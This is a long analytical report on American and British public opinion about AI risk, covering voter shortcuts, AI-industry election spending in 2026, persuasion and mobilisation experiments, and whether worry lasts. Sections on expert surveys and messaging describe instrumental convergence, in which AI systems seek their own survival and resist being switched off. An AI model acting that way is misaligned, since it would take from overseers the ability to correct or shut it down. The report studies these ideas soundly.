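| 104 | The insurance industry | Payouts regardless of who caused an accident, and a limit on lawyers' share | 25% |
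| 106 | The insurance industry | A limit on lawyers' share | 47% |

The political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used this election to test whether voters need to understand what they are voting on. He surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls, asking how they had voted, what they knew about the contents of the measures, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. Voters who knew little about the contents but could identify the industry's position voted much like the well informed. Those who knew neither voted differently from both groups.

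This is encouraging for David because it suggests that people can make sensible choices about a policy without a causal story. It also suggests that spending money may not be enough to win an election, since the industry's own two measures failed and the only measure to pass was Proposition 103, which the industry opposed.

Lupia could not randomly assign knowledge, so people who knew the industry's position may have differed in other ways, such as talking more about politics. The comparison also assumes that well-informed voters chose what suited them. Later research on Proposition 7, a 2008 California energy measure, found that knowing the facts about it did not help voters match their votes to their preferences. People who vote like the well informed may therefore still not be choosing what suits them.

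### When the cue stops working

The Californian shortcut depended on voters knowing which side the insurers were on, knowing what the insurers wanted, and wanting the opposite. Drivers wanted lower premiums and insurers did not, so a measure that insurers supported was probably bad for drivers.

A small calculation shows how much depends on that opposition. Suppose each possible measure brings a voter some gain or loss and brings the industry another, and that across measures the two follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, with correlation *r*. A voter who simply opposes whatever the industry supports then chooses correctly with probability

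½ + arcsin(−*r*)/π

If the two interests are exactly opposed (*r* = −1), the voter is always right. The voter is right two times out of three at *r* = −0.5, and half the time at *r* = 0.

AI companies and workers may have strongly opposed interests on jobs, because part of what the companies sell is a saving on wages. Their interests conflict much less on extinction, because the companies' owners would die too. The owners differ from the public in how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much risk they will accept to make a profit or beat a rival. Opposing whatever the companies want is therefore a better guide to policy on layoffs than to policy on loss of control.

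The shortcut also requires the industry to have one position, and AI companies and their funders have at least two. A voter who learns that Anthropic supports stronger safety rules can take this as honest concern, or as an attempt to burden smaller competitors with rules that Anthropic can easily afford to follow. To decide which it is, she would have to know what the rules do, and the shortcut was meant to make that unnecessary. It may still work where the companies' interests coincide, as on data centres, which every large AI developer needs.

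### AI money in the 2026 elections

The 2026 US elections tested these inferences, because two networks with AI industry money spent heavily and disagreed about regulation. Both worked through super PACs, political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First Action, a non-profit that wants stronger safeguards, received $40 million from Anthropic and has ties to three super PACs.

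The sides were less tidy than this description suggests. The OpenAI money came from the company's president and its investors, and Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, however, personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. A voter who knew only that "AI companies" were paying would not have known which side the money was meant to help.

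Most voters did not know even that much. *The midterms' new big players are pushing agendas* (Doherty, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reported an April Politico poll in which 9% of Americans had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. Asked which industry was spending most on the elections, 29% wrongly named oil and gas, a larger share than named AI and technology. GZERO Media notes that Public First, the firm that ran the poll, is unrelated to Public First Action.

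The advertising did little to inform them. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. Leading the Future gave $20 million to a group aimed at Democrats and another $20 million to one aimed at Republicans. The Democratic group praised a Utah candidate because he "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while the Republican group called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience. According to an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

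When the Politico poll told respondents about the candidates' backers in hypothetical contests, people were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules. This is weaker evidence about money than it seems, because the question also told people what the backers wanted, so they may have been choosing the policy. In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which AI money put voters off more than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group.

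The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written a law that requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (KERA News, 2026). Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and groups that favoured regulation spent up to $19 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who promised much the same AI policies. On the night he won, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

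Lasher was the favourite before the vote, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected AI money from both sides. Leading the Future could say that its target lost, and Public First could say that the winner agreed with it.

The November results are no easier to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the competitive races with a known result on the morning after the election. Five of them had drawn money from one of the two networks:

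| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4 million to $5 million from Leading the Future's groups for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, then $612,000 against her from the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | Don Davis (Democrat) |
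| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First's network against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First's network for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Pete Ricketts |

Democrats won four of the five races, whether the AI money came from supporters or opponents of regulation. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger about AI helped Democrats and that groups in favour of faster development struggled to turn money into victories. That may be right, but Democrats also won control of Congress that night, and Republicans in close races were likely to lose regardless of who paid for their advertisements. South Carolina is the best case for a backlash,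 because Andrews made AI an issue by calling her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Showing that the nickname or the money caused Graham's defeat would require comparing her result with those of similar Republicans who had no AI money.

Success rates don't settle it either. After the New York primary, CNBC counted 25 primary winners among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two still awaiting their primaries. Such groups can improve their record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this in the record of the cryptocurrency industry's main network, which won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sledge found in late October that just 5% of the AI groups'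 direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The money may have affected politicians more than voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what will happen if they lead a push for regulation. Those politicians know who is paying and what the payers want. The insurance cue was useful to Californian voters because they had the same kind of knowledge, which the public mostly lacks in 2026.

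The spending also drew attention to AI. Bores said it had helped to "elevate the issue", and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that the industry's groups had made AI more visible to voters. As of June, however, AI was still not a priority. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, it ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other.

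### Taking an expert's word

Deferring to experts is another shortcut. It is sensible if the experts know the subject, have no stake in the answer and reached the same conclusion independently. For example, a patient has good reason to accept a diagnosis that three doctors at different hospitals each made on their own.

Agreement counts for less if the experts have learned from the same sources. Suppose *n* experts each estimate a risk, their errors are equally large on average, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average from

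*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

fully independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred experts are worth about five. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the alarm of September 2026, and the Anthropic alignment chief who backed him up had worked at the same company and had probably seen much of the same evidence. Two such warnings are worth more than one, but less than two from people who had never met.

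Experts on AI also disagree. In a questionnaire, the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents that some experts feared highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, while others thought those concerns exaggerated. That description is fair, so someone who wants to defer to experts gets two opposite answers. But their disagreement is not a reason to relax. If David gives equal weight to experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and to experts who put it at 0.1%, his own estimate should be about 5%, and most people would refuse to board a plane with that chance of crashing.

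The people who know most about the strongest AI systems tend to work for the companies that build them, so a listener often has to choose between an expert with inside knowledge and one with no stake. Lupia and another political scientist, Mathew McCubbins, later studied how people decide whom to believe, the subject of a book announced by Newswise (1998). In their account, a listener has reason to trust a speaker who knows the subject and shares the listener's interests. When their interests differ, the listener has more reason to trust the speaker if lying would bring a penalty, if someone is likely to check the claim, or if the speaker has to give something up to make it.

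Coxon gave up a job to issue his warning, which makes it hard to dismiss as advertising, though public attention can be a reward too. An employee who warns and stays may be risking his position, or may be making his employer's product sound impressive. Amodei's call for the leading companies to slow down together is harder to interpret, because a joint slowdown would hold back his competitors as well as his own firm. Outsiders could judge such warnings better if independent evaluators had enough access to the companies' systems to check the claims.

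Whether warnings from authority figures influence the public is uncertain. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings had made people more interested in regulating AI. They relied partly on internet searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a poor test of deference, since someone who trusts an expert may see no need to look anything up. The search data also predate the warnings of 2026.

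David can justify saying he is very concerned by deferring to experts. Deferring helps him much less when the pollster asks what the government should do, because experts who share his fear recommend different things, from an international halt to a slowdown agreed among the leading American companies.

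## What happens when people are given a mechanism or a nearer harm

Explaining to David how AI would cause the harm he fears might help him choose between these remedies. Many campaigners would rather talk to him about a nearer harm, such as losing his job. Researchers have tried both approaches, though seldom in the same study.

### How well people think they understand things

People who believe they already understand something have little reason to listen to an explanation of it. Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 experiments found that people overestimated how well they understood zips and other everyday things. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

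According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people were more overconfident about mechanisms than about facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. So if David thinks he can retell *The Terminator*, he is probably right, but he is more likely to be wrong if he thinks he can explain how engineers could lose control of an AI system.

Using a device can add to the confusion. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. Someone who uses a chatbot every day could easily do the same. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also feel that they know whatever a search engine or an AI could quickly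 tell them, and this false confidence will grow as answers get easier to obtain.

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues applied the idea to politics in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013). They asked 198 Americans how well they understood six policies, such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then had each person explain two of them. Self-rated understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

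Opinions also moved towards the middle. Fernbach and colleagues asked people to rate their position on a policy from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), and measured extremity as the distance from 4. Among the 87 people who gave their position both before and after explaining how the policy worked, average extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, people who listed reasons for their view instead of explaining the policy did not become more moderate. In a third, explaining a policy made people less willing to donate to a group that campaigned on it.

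If the same were true of AI, an opponent could weaken support for an AI policy among people without a causal story just by asking them how the policy was supposed to work. But the moderation has not replicated. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people (the original analysis had 112), and the third once, with 343. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one other attempt, by Walker and colleagues (2023), which also failed.

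In these experiments, people who tried to explain a policy found that they understood it less well than they had thought, but they still supported what they had supported before. Similarly, a pollster who asked David what happens after the machines wake up might embarrass him without making him less worried. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments were about policies rather than dangers, but they give some reason to doubt that his worry depends on feeling well informed.

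### Explaining the greenhouse effect

The best evidence on what happens when people are given a mechanism, rather than asked for one, comes from climate change, where the basic explanation fits in a paragraph. Sunlight passes through the atmosphere and warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb some of that infrared light and slow its escape, so the planet warms when people add more of these gases.

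Hardly any of the Americans whom the psychologist Michael Ranney and his colleagues asked could explain the mechanism of global warming. *Improving Americans' Modest Global Warming Knowledge* (Ranney, Clark and colleagues, 2012) reported an experiment on 149 people in which a 400-word explanation greatly improved knowledge and also raised acceptance of climate change. Ranney and Clark's fuller set of studies (2016) found the same with explanations that took between two and ten minutes. The gains were still detectable about five weeks later.

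Other teams have found similar effects. Taube, Ranney and colleagues report in *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts* that Joslyn and Demnitz (2020) adapted the explanation and found that it increased how much people would give to a climate cause, most of all among conservatives. The effect among conservatives is surprising if people reject facts that don't suit their politics. Washington State University's *Knowledge of greenhouse gas effect shifts public opinion on global warming* describes further experiments in which short tutorials changed the attitudes of a significant share of participants.

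Taube and colleagues' own results are more mixed. Across four studies with 845 participants, explaining the mechanism raised acceptance in some experiments but not in others, and it did no better than describing the consequences of warming in the one experiment that compared them. Perhaps any clear and credible information about climate change helps, and the causal steps add nothing special. But the studies measured acceptance, and the steps might matter more for choosing a remedy. Someone who knows only that sea levels will rise could reasonably ask for sea walls. Learning what the gases do would give that person a reason to ask for lower emissions.

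It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Climate scientists agree on the greenhouse mechanism, but specialists dispute nearly every step of the argument that humans could lose control of AI. Ranney's readers also had to accept that a problem existed, while most Americans already say they are concerned about AI. An explanation can't raise their concern as much, though it could still change what they are concerned about.

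### Eleven arguments and 500 people

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a study of which causal stories about AI persuade the public. In 2024, about 570 Americans took part in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave the estimate again. Ten of the arguments came from AI Impacts' own list, and one was a control.

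Of the 500 people in the main round, about 100 (20%) raised their estimate, about 75 (15%) lowered it and the rest left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3%. If everyone who changed their estimate had tossed a coin to decide the direction, a gap at least this large between the two groups would appear about 7% of the time. The poll is therefore barely strong enough to show that reading an argument raised people's estimates at all.

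An earlier version of the survey, which listed counterarguments under each argument, had the opposite effect. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. Many of those who lowered it said they had found the argument fairly compelling. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur only about once in 80 tries, so the fall is better established than the rise, despite the small sample. But AI Impacts did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments, so another difference between the survey rounds could have contributed to the reversal.

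The way people gave their estimate of the chance of human extinction also affected it. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Before reading anything, the average estimate was 24% and the median 11%. People with buttons gave much lower estimates even at that stage, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. People with sliders changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. If buttons can noticeably lower a person's estimate, that person probably had no firm estimate to begin with.

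The control argument said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production, but AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two real arguments, and third from the top for being compelling. Many people may be unable to tell an argument about extinction from an unrelated paragraph. Or they may have understood "compelling" to mean "true", in which case a high score for the music paragraph was sensible.

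The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, raised estimates least. Participants who saw it read that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". A reader of the post suggested that this number pulled people's answers towards it, which would explain the poor result, because more than half of participants had started above 5%. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast or people gaining access to catastrophic tools. Arguments about machines with bad goals came next. But only about 45 people read each argument, so this ranking is weak evidence at most.

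AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful analysis or error checking. The poll can support the modest conclusion that a single paragraph of argument does not move most people very far, but it can't show which mechanism is most persuasive. It is also weak evidence of what a good explanation could do, since reading a paragraph in an online survey is a poor substitute for a conversation.

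A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement on AI safety, seems to contradict it. Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. The figure in AI Impacts' main round was 20%, and the difference probably comes from the question. AI Impacts asked for an estimate twice and compared the answers, while Wilson asked people how the text had affected them. Wilson's participants could also guess the hoped-for answer, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's early tests, and 20 were friends and family.

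Wilson's texts allow a direct comparison of mechanisms. One explained that AI systems interpret goals literally, and that almost any goal gives them a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It increased concern least, while a story about people gradually losing control increased it most. The differences between the four texts could easily be due to chance, but the order resembles the one in AI Impacts' poll, where familiar human processes also did better than machines with strange goals.

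### An hour at Harvard

People at a public event get a much longer explanation and can ask questions. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. He then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the university's physics department, who raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that about 180 people attended and 89 answered the same survey before and after.

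The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, a move of one step among the seven ranges people could choose from. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority was already 93%, so it had little room to rise, but strong agreement went from 73% to 85%. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates.

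Newcomers changed most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| How much people had heard before | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

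Two of the ten self-described experts account for the entire fall in the last row, so the fall isn't evidence that experts found the case weak. The pattern among the others makes sense, because people who had already heard the arguments had less to learn. For the same reason, a survey of people who already follow AI may underestimate how much an explanation can affect everyone else.

Counterarguments lowered estimates in the AI Impacts poll, but estimates rose at Harvard even though Kestin raised several counterarguments. For example, he asked whether language models might be safer than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values better. Soares could reply immediately, whereas AI Impacts' participants saw counterarguments with no reply. A reader of the AI Impacts post had suggested adding replies to see whether the effect would disappear. If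 replies explain the difference, people need to know the causal story well enough to defend it.

The audience was self-selected, though, and its average estimate before the talk was twice that of AI Impacts' participants. The speaker and the moderator ran the survey, and some people may have given a higher number to be polite, even on an anonymous form. The survey had no comparison group and no follow-up. Nobody asked the audience to explain the mechanism afterwards, so it is unclear whether the newcomers learned how AI could escape human control or only that the speaker was confident it would.

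### Experts who had not met the arguments

People can know a lot about AI without knowing the arguments about existential risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. One question was whether they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal.

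Most of the experts did not know the idea well, though the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. According to its summary, 21% had heard of the idea. In the detailed results, 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name, so at least 37% must have known something about it. Either way, many experts were unfamiliar with one of the main steps in the account of how humans could lose control.

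Respondents who were least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned. They tended to see AI as a tool and to agree that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, a statement that 35% of the whole sample accepted. Instrumental convergence challenges that statement, because a system that expects to be switched off has a reason to prevent it. Field concludes that people explaining AI safety should start with the basic concepts.

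The correlation doesn't show that learning the concepts would make these experts worry. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI risk, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship for people interested in it. Field emailed 1,090 people, and only about 10% replied. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that the worried experts need to learn more. Before the talk, people in the Harvard audience who had heard more about the subject gave no higher estimates than those who had heard less.

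Seventy-seven percent of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though many lacked a standard account of how a catastrophe could happen. Some of them presumably had a different account in mind, such as misuse. Others may have been much like David, worried about a danger without being able to explain how it would come about.

### Believing something and acting on it

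These studies are all about persuasion, which changes what people believe or which policies they favour. They don't cover mobilisation, which means getting people to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a representative. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal from the British research group Social Change Lab, describes a "mobilization gap" in AI safety, where majorities share the concern but very few people act on it.

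Trippenbach and colleagues at the Seismic Foundation and elsewhere studied which messages would mobilise people. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four messages and, on each screen, picked the one that would do most to make them act and the one that would do least.

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about mental health and inequality did worse, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last for most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds placed it fourth out of six.

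This method forces people to choose, which is useful because respondents often give every message a high rating if they can. In its simplest form, a message's score is

(times picked as most − times picked as least) / times shown

Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores must average zero. The scores therefore show only how the themes rank against each other, whether all of the messages would get people to protest or none would. The test shows that Americans think a message about jobs would move them more than a message about extinction, but not that either would get anyone to act, since respondents only predicted what they would do.

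Trippenbach and colleagues also report a focus-group finding that counts against their own ranking. People cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who responds to a message about AI and jobs by signing up for an evening course has acted, but hasn't put pressure on a politician.

Social Change Lab later tested action more directly in a randomised trial, described in the LessWrong forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. In March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

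Extinction ranked low in both countries, which makes the result more believable. The two studies agree less well about jobs, partly because Seismic did not test environmental messages. The petition is weaker evidence for the ranking than it appears, because the post reports the share of all participants who signed, not the share for each harm. A score of 14 next to a score of 100 does not necessarily mean that one seventh as many people acted.

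Messages about nearer harms can also change people's views on policy. In an experiment on 2,142 Americans in November 2025, Brodeur and his co-authors found that negative messages about AI's effects on the environment raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. Whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

None of these studies separates the effect of the harm from the effect of explaining it. Seismic's messages were all about a sentence long, which left no room for the existential ones to explain how AI would cause the harm. A message about jobs needs less explanation because readers already know what happens to someone who is laid off. Messages about extinction may do badly because people find it remote, or because one sentence is too short to explain how it would happen. To find out, an experiment would have to vary both the harm and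 whether it is explained. Some people would read about job losses and others about loss of control, and half of each group would also read how the harm would come about. If the explanation narrowed the gap between the two harms, campaigners would have a reason to spend longer explaining, and if it didn't, they would have a reason to focus on a different harm.

### Where campaigners disagree

Campaigners who want to start with nearer harms can point to how many people take part. In February 2026, about 300 people came to a PauseAI protest in London, the campaign group's biggest so far. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was dropped. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares the two cases and argues that the public will not organise around extinction.

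Signing a petition takes much less effort than joining a march, so the numbers are not a fair comparison. The two causes also differ in more than how near the harm is. The people in Pennsylvania had a particular building to oppose and a planning decision they could influence, while someone who fears extinction has no similar local decision to influence. John Sherman, who runs a campaign group called the AI Risk Network, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that the task is less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference". If he is right, a campaign about loss of control might gain more from a specific, winnable demand than from switching to a different harm.

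Trippenbach and colleagues give psychological reasons for starting with nearer harms. People push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives. Research on other subjects supports each of these tendencies, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for them in the case of AI. If people push away reminders of death, they should reject messages about extinction, yet Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and the Harvard talk both made people slightly more inclined to believe in a catastrophe. Such messages do seem to change beliefs a little, but there is stronger evidence that they fail to produce action.

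Research on social movements offers another argument for focusing on nearer harms. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), a member of Social Change Lab listed grievance as the first of five ingredients that movements need, and noted that existing protests about AI, such as the campaigns that got some cities to ban facial recognition, remained scattered and dealt with specific harms. Alex McCoy of the political group Humans First thinks a coalition could unite them. He told Transformer that protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are about "symptoms" of executives having enormous power and no guardrails, a problem that also worries people who fear extinction.

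Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks such a coalition would end up dropping existential risk, because its members would have joined for other reasons. He also doubts that popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, make good policy. He thinks a badly run popular movement could damage the AI safety community's main strengths, which are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will decide what goes into the law. Neither man can yet point to an AI coalition large enough to test these predictions.

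Anger can also lead to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer suggests that a broad movement would have given people like him a peaceful outlet. One attack is far too little evidence for that, or for the opposite view that frightening messages cause violence. The risk also exists inside the movement. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman shortly after hiring him, when a recording emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted it.

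The best example on the other side is ControlAI, a campaign group that explained the danger of losing control of AI directly to British politicians. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the group's team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. The example is stronger evidence because the post argues against leading with extinction when speaking to the public. ControlAI needed a meeting with each politician long enough to explain the mechanism and answer objections, much as Soares could at Harvard, but it did not need to make its audience angry or draw a large crowd.

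Campaigners who prefer to focus on nearer harms have two good replies. First, nobody knows how many of the same politicians would have backed similar measures after a briefing on children or jobs, because ControlAI's campaign was not an experiment. Second, politicians risk little by making a public statement. The British government's planned AI bill remained stalled, and supporters of a bill may need voters' support when companies lobby against it. The direct approach could still matter if an incident suddenly forces Parliament to act, because a hundred politicians who understand the danger would have some idea of what to ask for.

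The two sides are partly talking about different audiences, since Seismic and Social Change Lab tested members of the public and ControlAI spoke to lawmakers. A short explanation in person can work on a few hundred legislators, but no organisation can give every voter an hour with an expert. A campaign could therefore follow both sets of evidence without contradicting itself.

The harder disagreement is over what happens to people a campaign recruits with a nearer harm. Sherman, whose main concern is extinction, says that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". The LessWrong post takes the same approach with parents. A mother who learns why companies cannot make a chatbot reliably safe for her son may begin to see why they could not reliably control a far more powerful system. This is plausible because the same mechanism underlies both problems. It is less plausible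 for someone who joins because of data centre noise, since the noise doesn't help explain how an AI could resist being switched off. Nobody seems to have followed either kind of recruit for long enough to find out.

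## Whether worry without a mechanism lasts

Support for a policy is durable if people still favor it months or years later, continue to favor it after hearing a good case against it, and act on that support, for instance when they vote. Support can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For more than a decade, over four in five Americans have told pollsters they want background checks on all gun buyers, yet that view has rarely decided an election.

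There is little evidence on how counterarguments affect worry about AI. People's estimates of the risk fell in a small survey that presented objections, but rose at Harvard, where a speaker answered the objections. There is more evidence on whether worry lasts and how it affects votes, but almost none of it distinguishes people who can describe how AI would do harm from people who can't.

### A steady total can hide changing minds

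Suppose 60% of people say in March that they are worried about AI, and 60% say so again in July. The natural conclusion is that the same people are still worried. But the totals would also match if each person answered independently each time, with a 60% chance of saying "worried":

| | Worried in July | Not worried in July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried in March | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| Not worried in March | 24% | 16% | 40% |
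| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

In this case 24% of people (0.6 × 0.4) stop being worried and another 24% start, so nearly half change their answer but the share who are worried stays the same.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined Americans who had answered the same survey questions several times between 1956 and 1960. He concluded that a small group had a firm opinion on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and that the rest answered more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were vague, so people with a settled view could still give different answers on different days. The dispute matters for AI because a campaign can push someone with no opinion in any direction, while someone whose answers vary because the question is vague has a firmer view than those answers suggest.

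To find out how many people switch, researchers have to question the same people twice. If a share *p* gives one answer in both surveys, and *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers, the share who switch in each direction is

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

If *p* is 60%, the share is 24% when the answers are unrelated (*r* = 0) and zero when everyone repeats their answer (*r* = 1).

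### The same people, four months apart

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two surveys of mostly the same people, in spring and summer. In spring, 42% of all adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 39% in summer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The correlation between people's spring and summer answers was 0.64.

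With *p* at about 40%, the formula implies that roughly 9% of people would have switched in each direction while the total barely moved. This is a rough estimate, because the correlation covers a five-point scale and leaves out people who weren't sure. Still, 0.64 is well above the zero we would expect if people had answered at random. The same people's reports of how often they used AI had a correlation of 0.66, so their opinion of AI was about as steady as their reports of their own use.

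Attitudes to data centres were less steady. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. The increase was about the same among people who answered both times, so a different mix of respondents doesn't explain it. The correlation between their two answers was 0.55, which means they did not all move by the same amount. Opposition that rose this quickly might also fall quickly, although people may have learned more about data centres as companies proposed to build them.

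These figures don't settle whether worry without a causal story lasts. The Annenberg Public Policy Center didn't ask about extinction or how AI would cause harm in either survey, and the surveys were only four months apart. A third survey of the same people would help with the dispute between Converse and Achen. Answers a year apart should agree less than answers four months apart if people are changing their minds, but about as much if people have settled views and answer carelessly.

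Researchers would also need to find out whether people with a causal story held steadier views, and rule out other reasons for any difference. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, notes that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, but can be more concerned about certain risks. Maria's knowledge might therefore change her views as well as make them steadier.

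### Rises, falls and reversals

Only overall totals are available for longer periods, and the longest series comes from Pew. TechSpot (2026) reports that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share more excited than concerned halved. The wording differed slightly in 2021, when Pew introduced the question with a short definition of AI.

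The other series are shorter. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives figures by age on whether AI does more harm than good. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 and 2026 by political outlook. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) tracks anger about AI.

| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
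|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | | | | 52% |
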